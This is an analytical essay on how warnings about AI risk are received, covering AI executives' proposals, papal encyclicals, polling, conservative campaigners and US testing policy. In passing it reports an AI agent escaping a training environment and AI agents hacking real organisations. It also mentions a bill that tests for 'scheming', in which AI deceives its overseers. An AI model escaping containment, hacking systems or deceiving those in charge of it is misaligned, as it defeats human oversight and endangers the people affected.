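Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies both waits to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. The table compares its results with the project's own.

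| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from essentially the same model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. They also assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the acceleration. Even so, they are awkward for Amodei. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a compulsory 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

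The people most frightened of AI were among those least impressed by Amodei's essay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments sought a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". These critics believe in the danger at least as strongly as he does, so their reactions are evidence about his remedy but little evidence of whether his warning persuades sceptics.

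### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity give up control over its own future.

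They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. If the companies measured perplexity on the same text, they could compare their models without revealing how they had built them.

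Constantin (2026) noticed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since a first proposal for an agreement among rivals can hardly contain all the terms. But the proposal fails the costly-signal test, because OpenAI gives up nothing until the others agree.

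OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. The pause might be evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI has not shown how large that cost was, and a company that cared only about its reputation and legal bills might also have paused after an accident. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence because no accident forced it. Neither company has yet given up anything as valuable as its competitive position.

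### How outsiders received the warnings

The September calls reached people who do not usually read about AI safety. Day's article in The American Conservative reported the three men's statements without mocking them. The Christian broadcaster CBN ran the headline *'Gambling with Our Lives': AI Execs All Agree the Tech Is Developing Dangerously Fast* (2026) and reported that leaders of both parties were promising to look more closely at the dangers. The headline quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic and had just left the industry. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

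Polling suggests that executives are not popular advocates. *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath's summary of a poll published by the Rainey Center, reports that 54% of American voters want technology executives to stay out of politics entirely, while 15% disagree. However, 81% thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. A voter could want Altman out of politics and still believe his warnings that his product is dangerous. Focus groups that hear executives quoted are a more direct test of whether voters believe such warnings.

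Russell Moore, an evangelical theologian who once led the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, asked readers of Christianity Today to consider AI executives' warnings even if they dislike the executives. He acknowledges that dislike in the title of his article, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). The subtitle is a question about why nobody cares when the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control. That description goes further than Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

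Moore is right that an unpleasant man can tell the truth, so disliking Musk is not a good enough reason to reject his warning. Moore has no AI company to promote, so readers who would never take an executive's word might accept his view that the executives deserve a hearing.

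## Popes and evangelical leaders on climate and AI, 2015 to 2026

Russell Moore asked Christians to take other people's warnings seriously. Other religious leaders have given warnings of their own, including several evangelicals who support Donald Trump and Pope Leo XIV, who published a long document on AI in May 2026. It is too early to know whether Leo changed many minds. But in 2015 his predecessor, Pope Francis, published a similar document on climate change, and researchers surveyed Americans before and after it appeared.

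Francis's *Laudato si'* was the first encyclical devoted to the environment. An encyclical is a formal letter of teaching, and few papal documents carry more authority. Francis cited the scientific consensus that humans are warming the planet and called acting on it a moral duty.

Climate campaigners hoped that Pope Francis could reach people they could not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017) explains that they expected a warning from the head of a socially conservative church to make American conservatives, especially Catholic ones, worry about climate change. Shortly before the encyclical came out, the Pew Research Center found that 62% of Catholic Democrats thought humans were changing the climate, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

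### What Americans thought after *Laudato si'*

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center commissioned 1,381 telephone interviews a week before the encyclical's release and another 1,374 two weeks after it. In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) found no sign that the encyclical had made the public as a whole more concerned. Liberals who had heard of it were more worried about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics also gave the Pope less credibility on the subject.

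Nan Li, the lead author, concluded that the encyclical had "backfired" with conservatives, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*. In her view, conservative Catholics were caught between the Pope and their political allies, and defended their existing beliefs by thinking less of the Pope. That would be a clear case of discounting, but it can be reasonable to trust someone less after he says something you believe is false. A Catholic who sincerely believed the climate scientists were wrong would have had some reason to doubt Francis's judgment on the climate, even while still trusting him on theology.

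Asheley Landrum and four colleagues used a better design, a panel, which interviews the same people more than once. After the release, they reached 602 of the original 1,381 people again. Those who knew about the encyclical had not become more convinced that climate change was serious or that it would hurt the poor. But they tended to find the Pope more credible on the subject, especially if they were liberals, and people who found him more credible were more concerned. Landrum compared Francis to a politician who "excited his base".

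The last step of that argument is shaky. Landrum and her colleagues treat the Pope's credibility as changing people's beliefs about the climate, but the effect could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about the climate will think well of a pope who agrees with them. The two Annenberg studies also share their first round of interviews, so they are not independent evidence.

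### Why awareness can't prove a backlash

Li's claim of a backlash depends on comparing people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not, and they were not randomly assigned to those groups. People who follow the news closely are more likely to hear about an encyclical, and they also tend to already have more partisan opinions.

Suppose 100 conservatives follow politics closely and rate the seriousness of climate change at 3 out of 10, while another 100 follow it less and rate it at 5. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second hear about the encyclical, the average rating will be 3.4 among those who have heard of it and 4.6 among those who haven't. The encyclical would appear to have lowered concern by 1.2 points, although nobody changed their mind. Among liberals, those who follow politics most closely worry more about the climate, so the encyclical would appear to have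 raised concern, and the two sides would look more polarised.

A real backlash is still possible. Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel found one in their experiment on "death panels", which randomly assigned who read the correction. To find one for *Laudato si'*, researchers would need to show that conservatives became less concerned than they had been before, by more than other news that month can explain, and not just that informed conservatives differed from uninformed ones.

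In May 2016, eleven months after Pope Francis's climate encyclical, a team led by Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University ran an online survey experiment with 1,212 American adults. Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* reports that half the participants, chosen at random, saw a photograph of Francis and were asked how familiar they were with his views on climate change. Everyone then answered three questions, including whether they considered climate change a moral or ethical issue. Those who had seen the photograph were more likely to say it was.

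Because the assignment was random, the photograph and the question must have caused the difference. But they only reminded people of something many already knew, and the researchers measured the result moments later. People can also call an issue moral without worrying about it. Nobody saw a photograph of a different person with the same views, so the experiment can't separate the Pope's effect from the effect of simply thinking about climate and morality.

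Landrum and a colleague (2022) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives had responded differently to Francis, and weaker, correlational evidence of a general "Francis effect". After the encyclical, Americans as a whole became slightly more likely to find the Pope credible, to worry about the climate and to see it as a moral issue, though these changes may not have lasted. These small shifts fit the small effects in the climate experiments. The campaigners' hope that a pope could win over conservatives in particular looks mistaken.

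### The Vatican and AI before Leo

In February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed. The Rome Call asked for AI to be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. It did not discuss machines that might escape human control.

Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser, helped shape the October 2025 statement and signed it. He has since written that "the development of superintelligence cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight".

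In January 2025, while Francis was still pope, two Vatican departments published a note called *Antiqua et Nova*. It is mostly about how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence and how AI affects work, education, medicine and relationships. But in a passage on autonomous weapons, *Antiqua et Nova* discusses the fear of some AI researchers that the technology poses an "existential risk", and calls for serious attention to the danger. The note has much less authority than an encyclical, and few people outside the Church read it.

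Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, seemed likely to go further. He said he had chosen his name partly because of the challenge that AI posed to human dignity, justice and labour. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on workers' rights and the limits of capitalism. Leo XIV signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it on 25 May.

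### Work, war, truth and power

The encyclical is 82 pages long, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report from the American bishops' conference (USCCB). Its main subjects are work, war, truth, and the power of a few companies. Leo worries about people losing their jobs to machines, and suggests retraining and new kinds of taxes. He also opposes letting AI make decisions to kill. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) highlights his comparison of the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth, and turns people into data points.

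Leo does not discuss superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) or biological weapons. He comes closest to the question of control when he attacks the race for "ever more powerful algorithms" and calls for AI to be "disarmed". Campaigners against superintelligence could use his line that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" as a slogan. But he goes on to explain that people should not abandon their capacity for relationship and love, so he seems to mean that nothing should take the place of human beings, rather than that a machine might overpower them.

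People worried about AI catastrophe disagreed about how much the encyclical helped their cause. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, read the call to disarm AI as direct support for international work on safety, because Leo was rejecting the arms-race thinking that endangers everyone. At the launch, Leo compared AI to nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) was much more critical. It compared parts of the encyclical to a 2022 AI ethics paper about biased algorithms and water use, and pointed out that *Antiqua et Nova* had at least raised catastrophic risk. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, said he could forgive other weaknesses for the sake of an alliance against reckless companies, but considered the omission of misaligned superintelligence a worse flaw.

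Levin is right that Leo's proposals could reduce the risk of catastrophe. If governments stopped racing one another, companies would have more time to make their systems safe. But Leo gives other reasons for wanting this, so the encyclical is a weaker warning about catastrophe than the sentence Sam Altman signed in 2023. A Catholic could accept every word of the encyclical and support strict regulation without knowing that some scientists expect to lose control of AI.

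A reader of Transformer's article replied that warning about dangers many people consider exaggerated could have been counterproductive. The climate experiments give this some support, since military leaders who talked about the environment did not persuade Republicans that it was under threat. People expect a pope to talk about dignity, labour and peace. If he had written about self-improving AI, some readers might have guessed that a safety researcher had drafted that part.

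### Evangelicals who are both excited and alarmed

Some American evangelicals have been more direct than Leo about losing control of AI. In May 2025, Johnnie Moore (not Russell Moore) and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump, and about a dozen prominent evangelicals signed the letter. Moore is a public relations executive who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Rodriguez leads a national organisation of Hispanic evangelicals.

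Most of the evangelicals' letter to Trump is friendly. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* quotes the letter's claim that "Divine Providence" had made Trump the world's leader in order to guide AI. The signatories wanted America to develop powerful tools quickly, to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they did not want "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked Trump to set up a council that would include people of faith and ethicists, and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

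Moore told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted America and its allies to dominate the new age, and complained that "paranoid policy" had kept nuclear power stations from being built for thirty years. He also listed "uncontrollable machines" among the dangers. This position has the same weakness as Mark Beall's argument about two races, because the same companies are pursuing both kinds of AI.

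The religious leaders who signed the letter asked for a council that would include religious leaders, perhaps because they wanted influence. That motive does not explain why they added a warning that the president's AI advisers would probably dislike. The signatories depended on Trump's goodwill for other things they cared about, but they risked little of it because the warning was only a small part of a very flattering letter.

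Five months later, in October, Moore signed the call for a ban on superintelligence and described building it as immoral. His position had not changed, because the letter had already ruled out machines of that kind. But the October statement left out the letter's point about moving faster than everyone else. A Republican who knows Moore only from that statement would think he is much more hostile to AI than he is.

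Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed the same statement. But in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a 2026 article for the Wall Street Journal, he wrote that regulation could be "a guardrail, not a brake". A prohibition on superintelligence is a brake on that technology, though Kim may see no conflict between prohibiting it and letting other AI develop quickly. In the article he praised Leo's encyclical and described a joint statement that he and leaders of several faiths had signed at the Vatican in October 2025. Its five principles were accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. These are closer to the Rome Call than to the ban on superintelligence, and most AI companies could endorse them without changing much.

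The Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, adopted a resolution on AI at its annual meeting in New Orleans in June 2023, two weeks after the statement on extinction. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* quotes the resolution's call for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, and its view that new technologies offer "unprecedented opportunities". According to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, no other national denomination had yet passed a definitive statement on the subject.

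Southern Baptist Convention resolutions do not bind any Baptist or Baptist organisation. The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), by a former head of the convention's public policy arm, calls them a serious sign of what Southern Baptists agree on at the time. Delegates, whom the convention calls "messengers", overwhelmingly approved the AI resolution, which makes it better evidence of ordinary believers' opinions than a letter from a dozen leaders. But nearly anyone could vote for "care and discernment". In June 2026 the convention's meeting in Orlando passed a resolution on a subject far from human extinction, the importance of in-person church as technology grows (Baptist Messenger, 2026).

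Leo, Johnnie Moore, Kim and the Southern Baptists all praise AI's benefits and warn about its risks. The praise probably makes their messages easier for believers to accept, since few people want to hear that a tool they use every day is evil. The mix also makes it hard to know what a congregation has learned from them. For example, someone could come away from Moore's letter mainly convinced that God wants America to build AI faster.

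Some religious work on AI is also less spontaneous than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute has offered grants for it.

### Whether a pope's warning surprises anyone

Popes have long criticised the social effects of new industries. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* describes *Magnifica Humanitas* as the latest in a series of documents, written over more than a century, in which popes have applied *Rerum Novarum* to the problems of their day. Leo had also been talking about AI since the start of his papacy. By May 2026, anyone who followed the Church would have expected him to issue an encyclical welcoming AI's benefits and expressing concern about its effects on human dignity.

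The likelihood ratio of Leo's warning is therefore low, though probably a little above 1. He could have chosen another subject for his first encyclical, so his choice of AI shows that he thinks it is important. But a pope who told companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible would be far more surprising, and so more informative.

Most of the people who were surprised were not Catholics. The Associated Press' *'Love My Woke Pope'* (2026) took its title from a post by an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers, whose author added, "I'm not even Catholic". Another user joked that atheism was leaving his body. They did not expect to agree with a pope and enjoyed finding that they did. But they seem to have already agreed with him about AI, so this looks like a repeat of Landrum's finding that Francis excited his base.

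A pope has some advantages that do not depend on surprise. At the launch of the encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah described how pride, ambition and the need to stay in business influence people in his industry, and said it was "enormously important" to have critics outside those incentives (Catholic Herald, 2026). Leo sells no AI and doesn't need votes, so it is hard to accuse him of hyping a product, although having an AI company's co-founder at the launch may have made him look a little less independent to a suspicious listener.

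Leo's weakness as a messenger is that he can judge no better than any other well-briefed outsider whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off. He has more authority on questions of value, especially among Catholics, such as whether a machine should be allowed to decide who dies or whether anyone should risk humanity's future for profit. This may be another reason why Leo was wise to concentrate the encyclical on values, even if it disappointed people who wanted a warning about extinction.

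### Which audiences a pope can reach

American Catholics are the most obvious audience, and most of them like Leo. Smith (2026), in *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*, reports a Pew survey of 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics. The survey ran from 26 May, the day after the encyclical came out, to 1 June.

| US Catholics' view of Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Catholics, favourable | 84% | 78% |
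| Leaning Democratic, favourable | 89% | 84% |
| Leaning Democratic, unfavourable | 2% | 5% |
| Leaning Republican, favourable | 84% | 72% |
| Leaning Republican, unfavourable | 6% | 22% |

This drop probably owes more to Leo's conflict with the Trump administration than to the encyclical. In April Leo had condemned the war in Iran and blamed war on leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence". Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". By the time of Pew's survey, 39% of Republican-leaning Catholics thought Leo had been too critical of the administration. Most of the drop had probably happened before anyone read the encyclical's views on AI, and few people could have absorbed its 82 pages in the week of the survey.

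The quarrel still matters for AI because it changed how Republicans see Leo. In an April poll by YouGov (2026), more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each of Leo's statements about the war. But when asked whom they agreed with more, 66% of Republicans chose Trump and Vice President JD Vance, and 10% chose Leo. Catholics as a whole preferred Leo by 42% to 31%, while Protestants narrowly preferred Trump and Vance. If Trump attacked Leo over AI, many Republicans who liked the Pope's ideas would probably side with the president. So far the White House has been less hostile to Leo over AI than it was over the war. Vance, a Catholic, called the encyclical "very profound", according to the Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026), though other cabinet members were less impressed.

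Leo also has an advantage that Francis lacked. American Catholics were already deeply divided by party on climate when Francis wrote about it, but they have less reason to split over AI. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans could therefore accept most of what Leo wrote without disagreeing with their friends. The risk is that Leo himself becomes a partisan figure, and that people then associate AI safety with Democrats and the pope.

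Regular churchgoers may be Leo's best audience. Of Catholics who attend Mass at least weekly, 85% have a favourable view of him, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never go. They are also the most likely to hear a priest talk about the encyclical. Leo is fairly popular outside the Church but less well known. The same Economist/YouGov poll found that 55% of all American adults had a favourable opinion of him, 23% had an unfavourable one, and 21% didn't know.

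### Opinion since the encyclical

The Economist/YouGov poll also asked people whether they agreed with five statements about AI. Two came from the encyclical, lightly edited. The pollsters did not reveal who had written any of them.

| Statement (shortened) | Source | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not feel joy or pain, or know what love, work and friendship mean | Leo | 83% | 7% |
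| We can embrace AI so long as we keep our capacity for relationship and love | Leo | 61% | 22% |
| AI will open up new ways of doing things that we cannot imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% |
| AI will change jobs as new tools have done throughout history | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | 22% | 50% |

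When respondents were shown two of Leo's statements about AI without his name, those who liked him and those who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates. In *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), YouGov took this to mean that his ideas about AI are less divisive than other aspects of his papacy. But the result doesn't show how people would respond if they knew the ideas were his, which anyone hoping to use him as a messenger needs to know. YouGov could test this by adding Leo's name to the statements for half the respondents.

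Scanlon missed this distinction in *Poll*, an article for the Catholic news agency OSV News, which reported that 61% and 83% of Americans "agreed with" the Pope. The respondents had agreed with two sentences, and may not have known that he had written about AI.

Leo's statements are popular partly because they are mild. Yudkowsky's is extreme even among people who worry about catastrophe, so the 22% who agree with it are not a fair measure of how many share the general concern. But it is the only one of the five statements that concerns extinction, and most people who had an opinion rejected it. A pope who repeated it would risk his credibility much more than Leo did.

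Many Catholics also agreed with Leo before he published anything. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) presents a March 2026 survey as a sign that Catholics share the Pope's conviction that AI should serve humanity. A company that sells software to churches surveyed 1,500 Americans, about 21% of them Catholic. If Catholics already shared that conviction in March, the same agreement in a later survey would not be evidence that the encyclical had persuaded them.

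Nobody seems to have published a study of *Magnifica Humanitas* with interviews before and after its release, like the Annenberg studies of *Laudato si'*. The closest evidence is a series of YouGov polls on the speed of AI development. Two weeks before the encyclical, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. A few days after it, 65% gave that answer to a similar question, and 63% did in late July. The polls don't show that Leo made Americans in general more worried about the pace of AI, though the change in wording may explain some of the first drop, and the figures might have fallen further without the encyclical.

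## Conservative politicians and broadcasters on AI, 2023 to 2026

Republicans who side with Donald Trump against the Pope can still hear from Trump supporters that AI is dangerous. Steve Bannon warns about it on his podcast, War Room, and Glenn Beck does so on his radio programme. Joe Allen, who became known through Bannon's podcast, gives the same warning in churches. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has wanted the federal government to regulate AI since at least 2023, when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing the most powerful models.

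Conservative politicians and broadcasters mean different things when they call AI "dangerous". A listener could share most of their worries about jobs, children and Silicon Valley and still think superintelligence is a fantasy.

### What each of them is afraid of

Beck is the most direct about catastrophe. In July 2025, after Elon Musk's company released its Grok 4 model, he called this "the last year that we have before things get really weird", according to The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). That October he interviewed Max Tegmark, hours after Tegmark's institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence. Beck told listeners that he had signed the call and that losing control of the technology would be "the end of humanity", according to the transcript on his website, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*

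When Beck asked about China, Tegmark replied that the Communist Party likes control too much to let anyone build a machine that would take that control away. Like Mark Beall, he distinguished a race for dominance from a suicidal race to superintelligence. Tegmark is a usual messenger for AI risk, but Beck endorsed the argument and brought it to his own audience.

Beck has since become gloomier. In The Blaze's *Glenn Beck* (2026), he says that nobody will ever control superintelligence and that any safeguard would be "a baby gate". He also passes on a rumour from an unnamed technology insider that Russia or China might start killing people who insist on building superintelligence, which gives sceptical listeners an easy reason to dismiss the rest of what he says.

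Beck has also proposed a constitutional amendment, set out in The Blaze's *18 months to dystopia* (2025), that would stop any AI from ever becoming a legal person. He wants this partly because he thinks nobody could shut down a machine that had civil rights. But the amendment expressly allows people to use AI in commerce, science and defence, so it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

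Bannon signed the same call for a ban, but he talks more about work and power. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had been warning for more than a year that AI could devastate jobs. In a speech to national conservatives, he objected that people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to America he doubted, were making decisions for everybody else. When he explained to CNN why Trump's voters dislike AI, he mentioned data centres, schools and jobs.

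Allen objects to AI on religious grounds. He used to rig lights and sound for concerts and has a degree in religion and science. Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* describes the talk he gave in March 2026 to several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas, whose pastor is a longtime Trump ally. Allen said that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI", and that AI preys on children. One slide showed AI executives' faces on the tentacles of a monster from a horror story. AI researchers use the same monster to joke about not knowing what goes on inside their models, so the slide also indirectly evoked the fear of losing control of AI.

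| Who | On loss of control or extinction | Other worries | What they have asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck | Says superintelligence would be uncontrollable and could end humanity | People merging with machines, AI with civil rights | A ban on superintelligence, an amendment against AI personhood |
| Bannon | Signed the call for a ban, but usually stresses other things | Jobs, schools, data centres, the power of technology companies | Compulsory testing and government approval |
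| Allen | Hinted at it in Dallas | AI as a false god, children | Mainly that people resist AI |
| Hawley | Wrote both into a bill | Workers, civil liberties, hacking | Compulsory testing, liability for developers |
| Governors Spencer Cox and Mike Braun | Not a main theme | Workers, consumers, states' power | Safety reviews, room for state laws |

### Hawley's bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which limits it to very large models. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, if asked, hand over code, training data and the finished model. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

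The department would test for loss of control and for "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it. It would also help Congress judge whether AI might "pose existential threats to humanity", and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence. These would include nationalisation, a remarkable proposal in a Republican's bill, even as an option for officials to study.

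The bill gives the department no power to reject a model, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that companies would submit information for "testing and approval". A developer that joined the programme and answered every request could release a system that had failed every test. The bill also defines loss of control very broadly, to include any AI system that breaks a rule set by its operators, so a chatbot that swore after being told not to would count.

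Campaigners against superintelligence liked the bill anyway. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls it "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks" and finds only small faults.

Hawley's own public arguments are more practical. In a press release quoted by FedScoop, he said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI". A year later he held a Senate hearing on AI agents that had hacked real organisations. He compared AI to any other product and said its makers should be responsible if it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

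### Defending the states

Conservatives won their clearest victory on AI in July 2025. Trump's budget bill had passed the House with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Bannon, Hawley and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that removed the clause.

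Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. But Republicans held 53 seats and a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so the clause might well have survived if no Republicans had objected.

Few of them objected because they feared a catastrophe. Blackburn was concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. The governors did not want to lose power to Washington, an objection one would expect from governors whether or not AI is dangerous.

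*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to block state AI laws. Trump signed an order against such laws the next month. States were still passing more of them by June 2026, including some on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Conservatives who defended the states for the sake of children or musicians had helped keep these laws on preventing a catastrophe possible, probably without meaning to.

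Republicans are still divided on whether national AI rules should override state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, drafted a bill with a Democrat that would set national rules and suspend state ones for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November 2026, Governors Cox of Utah and Braun of Indiana joined two Democratic governors in urging Congress to be careful about overriding the states. Cox said that nobody has to choose between innovation and safety. The governors' group, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, has a plan that includes independent safety reviews of advanced models and compulsory reports of serious incidents (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). The quotation in that headline is from Wes Moore of Maryland, one of the Democrats.

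### The letter of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, Bannon and 60 others wrote to Trump, asking him to order compulsory testing of the most powerful AI models and to require government approval before companies release them. Humans First, a conservative campaign group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter.

The press described the signatories as Trump allies, which was broadly fair, but few were powerful. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists others, including Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, which raises money for conservative candidates, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Two more, Brendan Steinhauser of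 the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, came from organisations that already campaigned on AI.

Their main argument was about misuse. They pointed out that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and wanted the same care for AI that could help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also appealed to dislike of AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their complaint about "unelected elites" and their statement that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves".

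This warning is about catastrophe through misuse, whereas Beck's is about losing control of AI. The signatories were also politically careful, telling Trump that compulsory testing was the kind of "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" he had always shown.

### What Trump signed instead

The White House was already arguing about testing. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Officials then spent weeks drafting an order on reviewing such models. Around the time of the letter, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested approving AI models the way the government approves drugs. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

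The draft order was much weaker than Bannon wanted. Companies could choose to let security agencies examine a model for up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing. On 21 May, six days after the letter, Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before it was due. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned him that morning to object. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called too.

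Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Sixty conservatives, most of them pastors, had just asked for something far stricter than the order, but people around the president still associated the order with the usual messengers on AI risk.

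On 2 June, Trump quietly signed a new order, which was still voluntary and cut the government's time to 30 days. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* that the White House said it was not overseeing all new models because that would be "government overreach".

There is no evidence that the letter made Trump more willing to sign something after all, though it might have done so slightly. Drafting of the order began before the letter, and a faction that reportedly included the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted it signed anyway. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University, doubted from the start that the letter would change policy by itself. He thought the coalition could have more influence over time by funding candidates and talking to church groups.

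The government soon did control some releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed another after officials became concerned about its capabilities. This was close to the approval the signatories had asked for, but officials were deciding case by case, in response to what particular models could do and with few published rules.

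Formal policy moved in the opposite direction. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, AI companies signed an agreement with Trump to police their own AI development, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories had said they did not trust self-policing.

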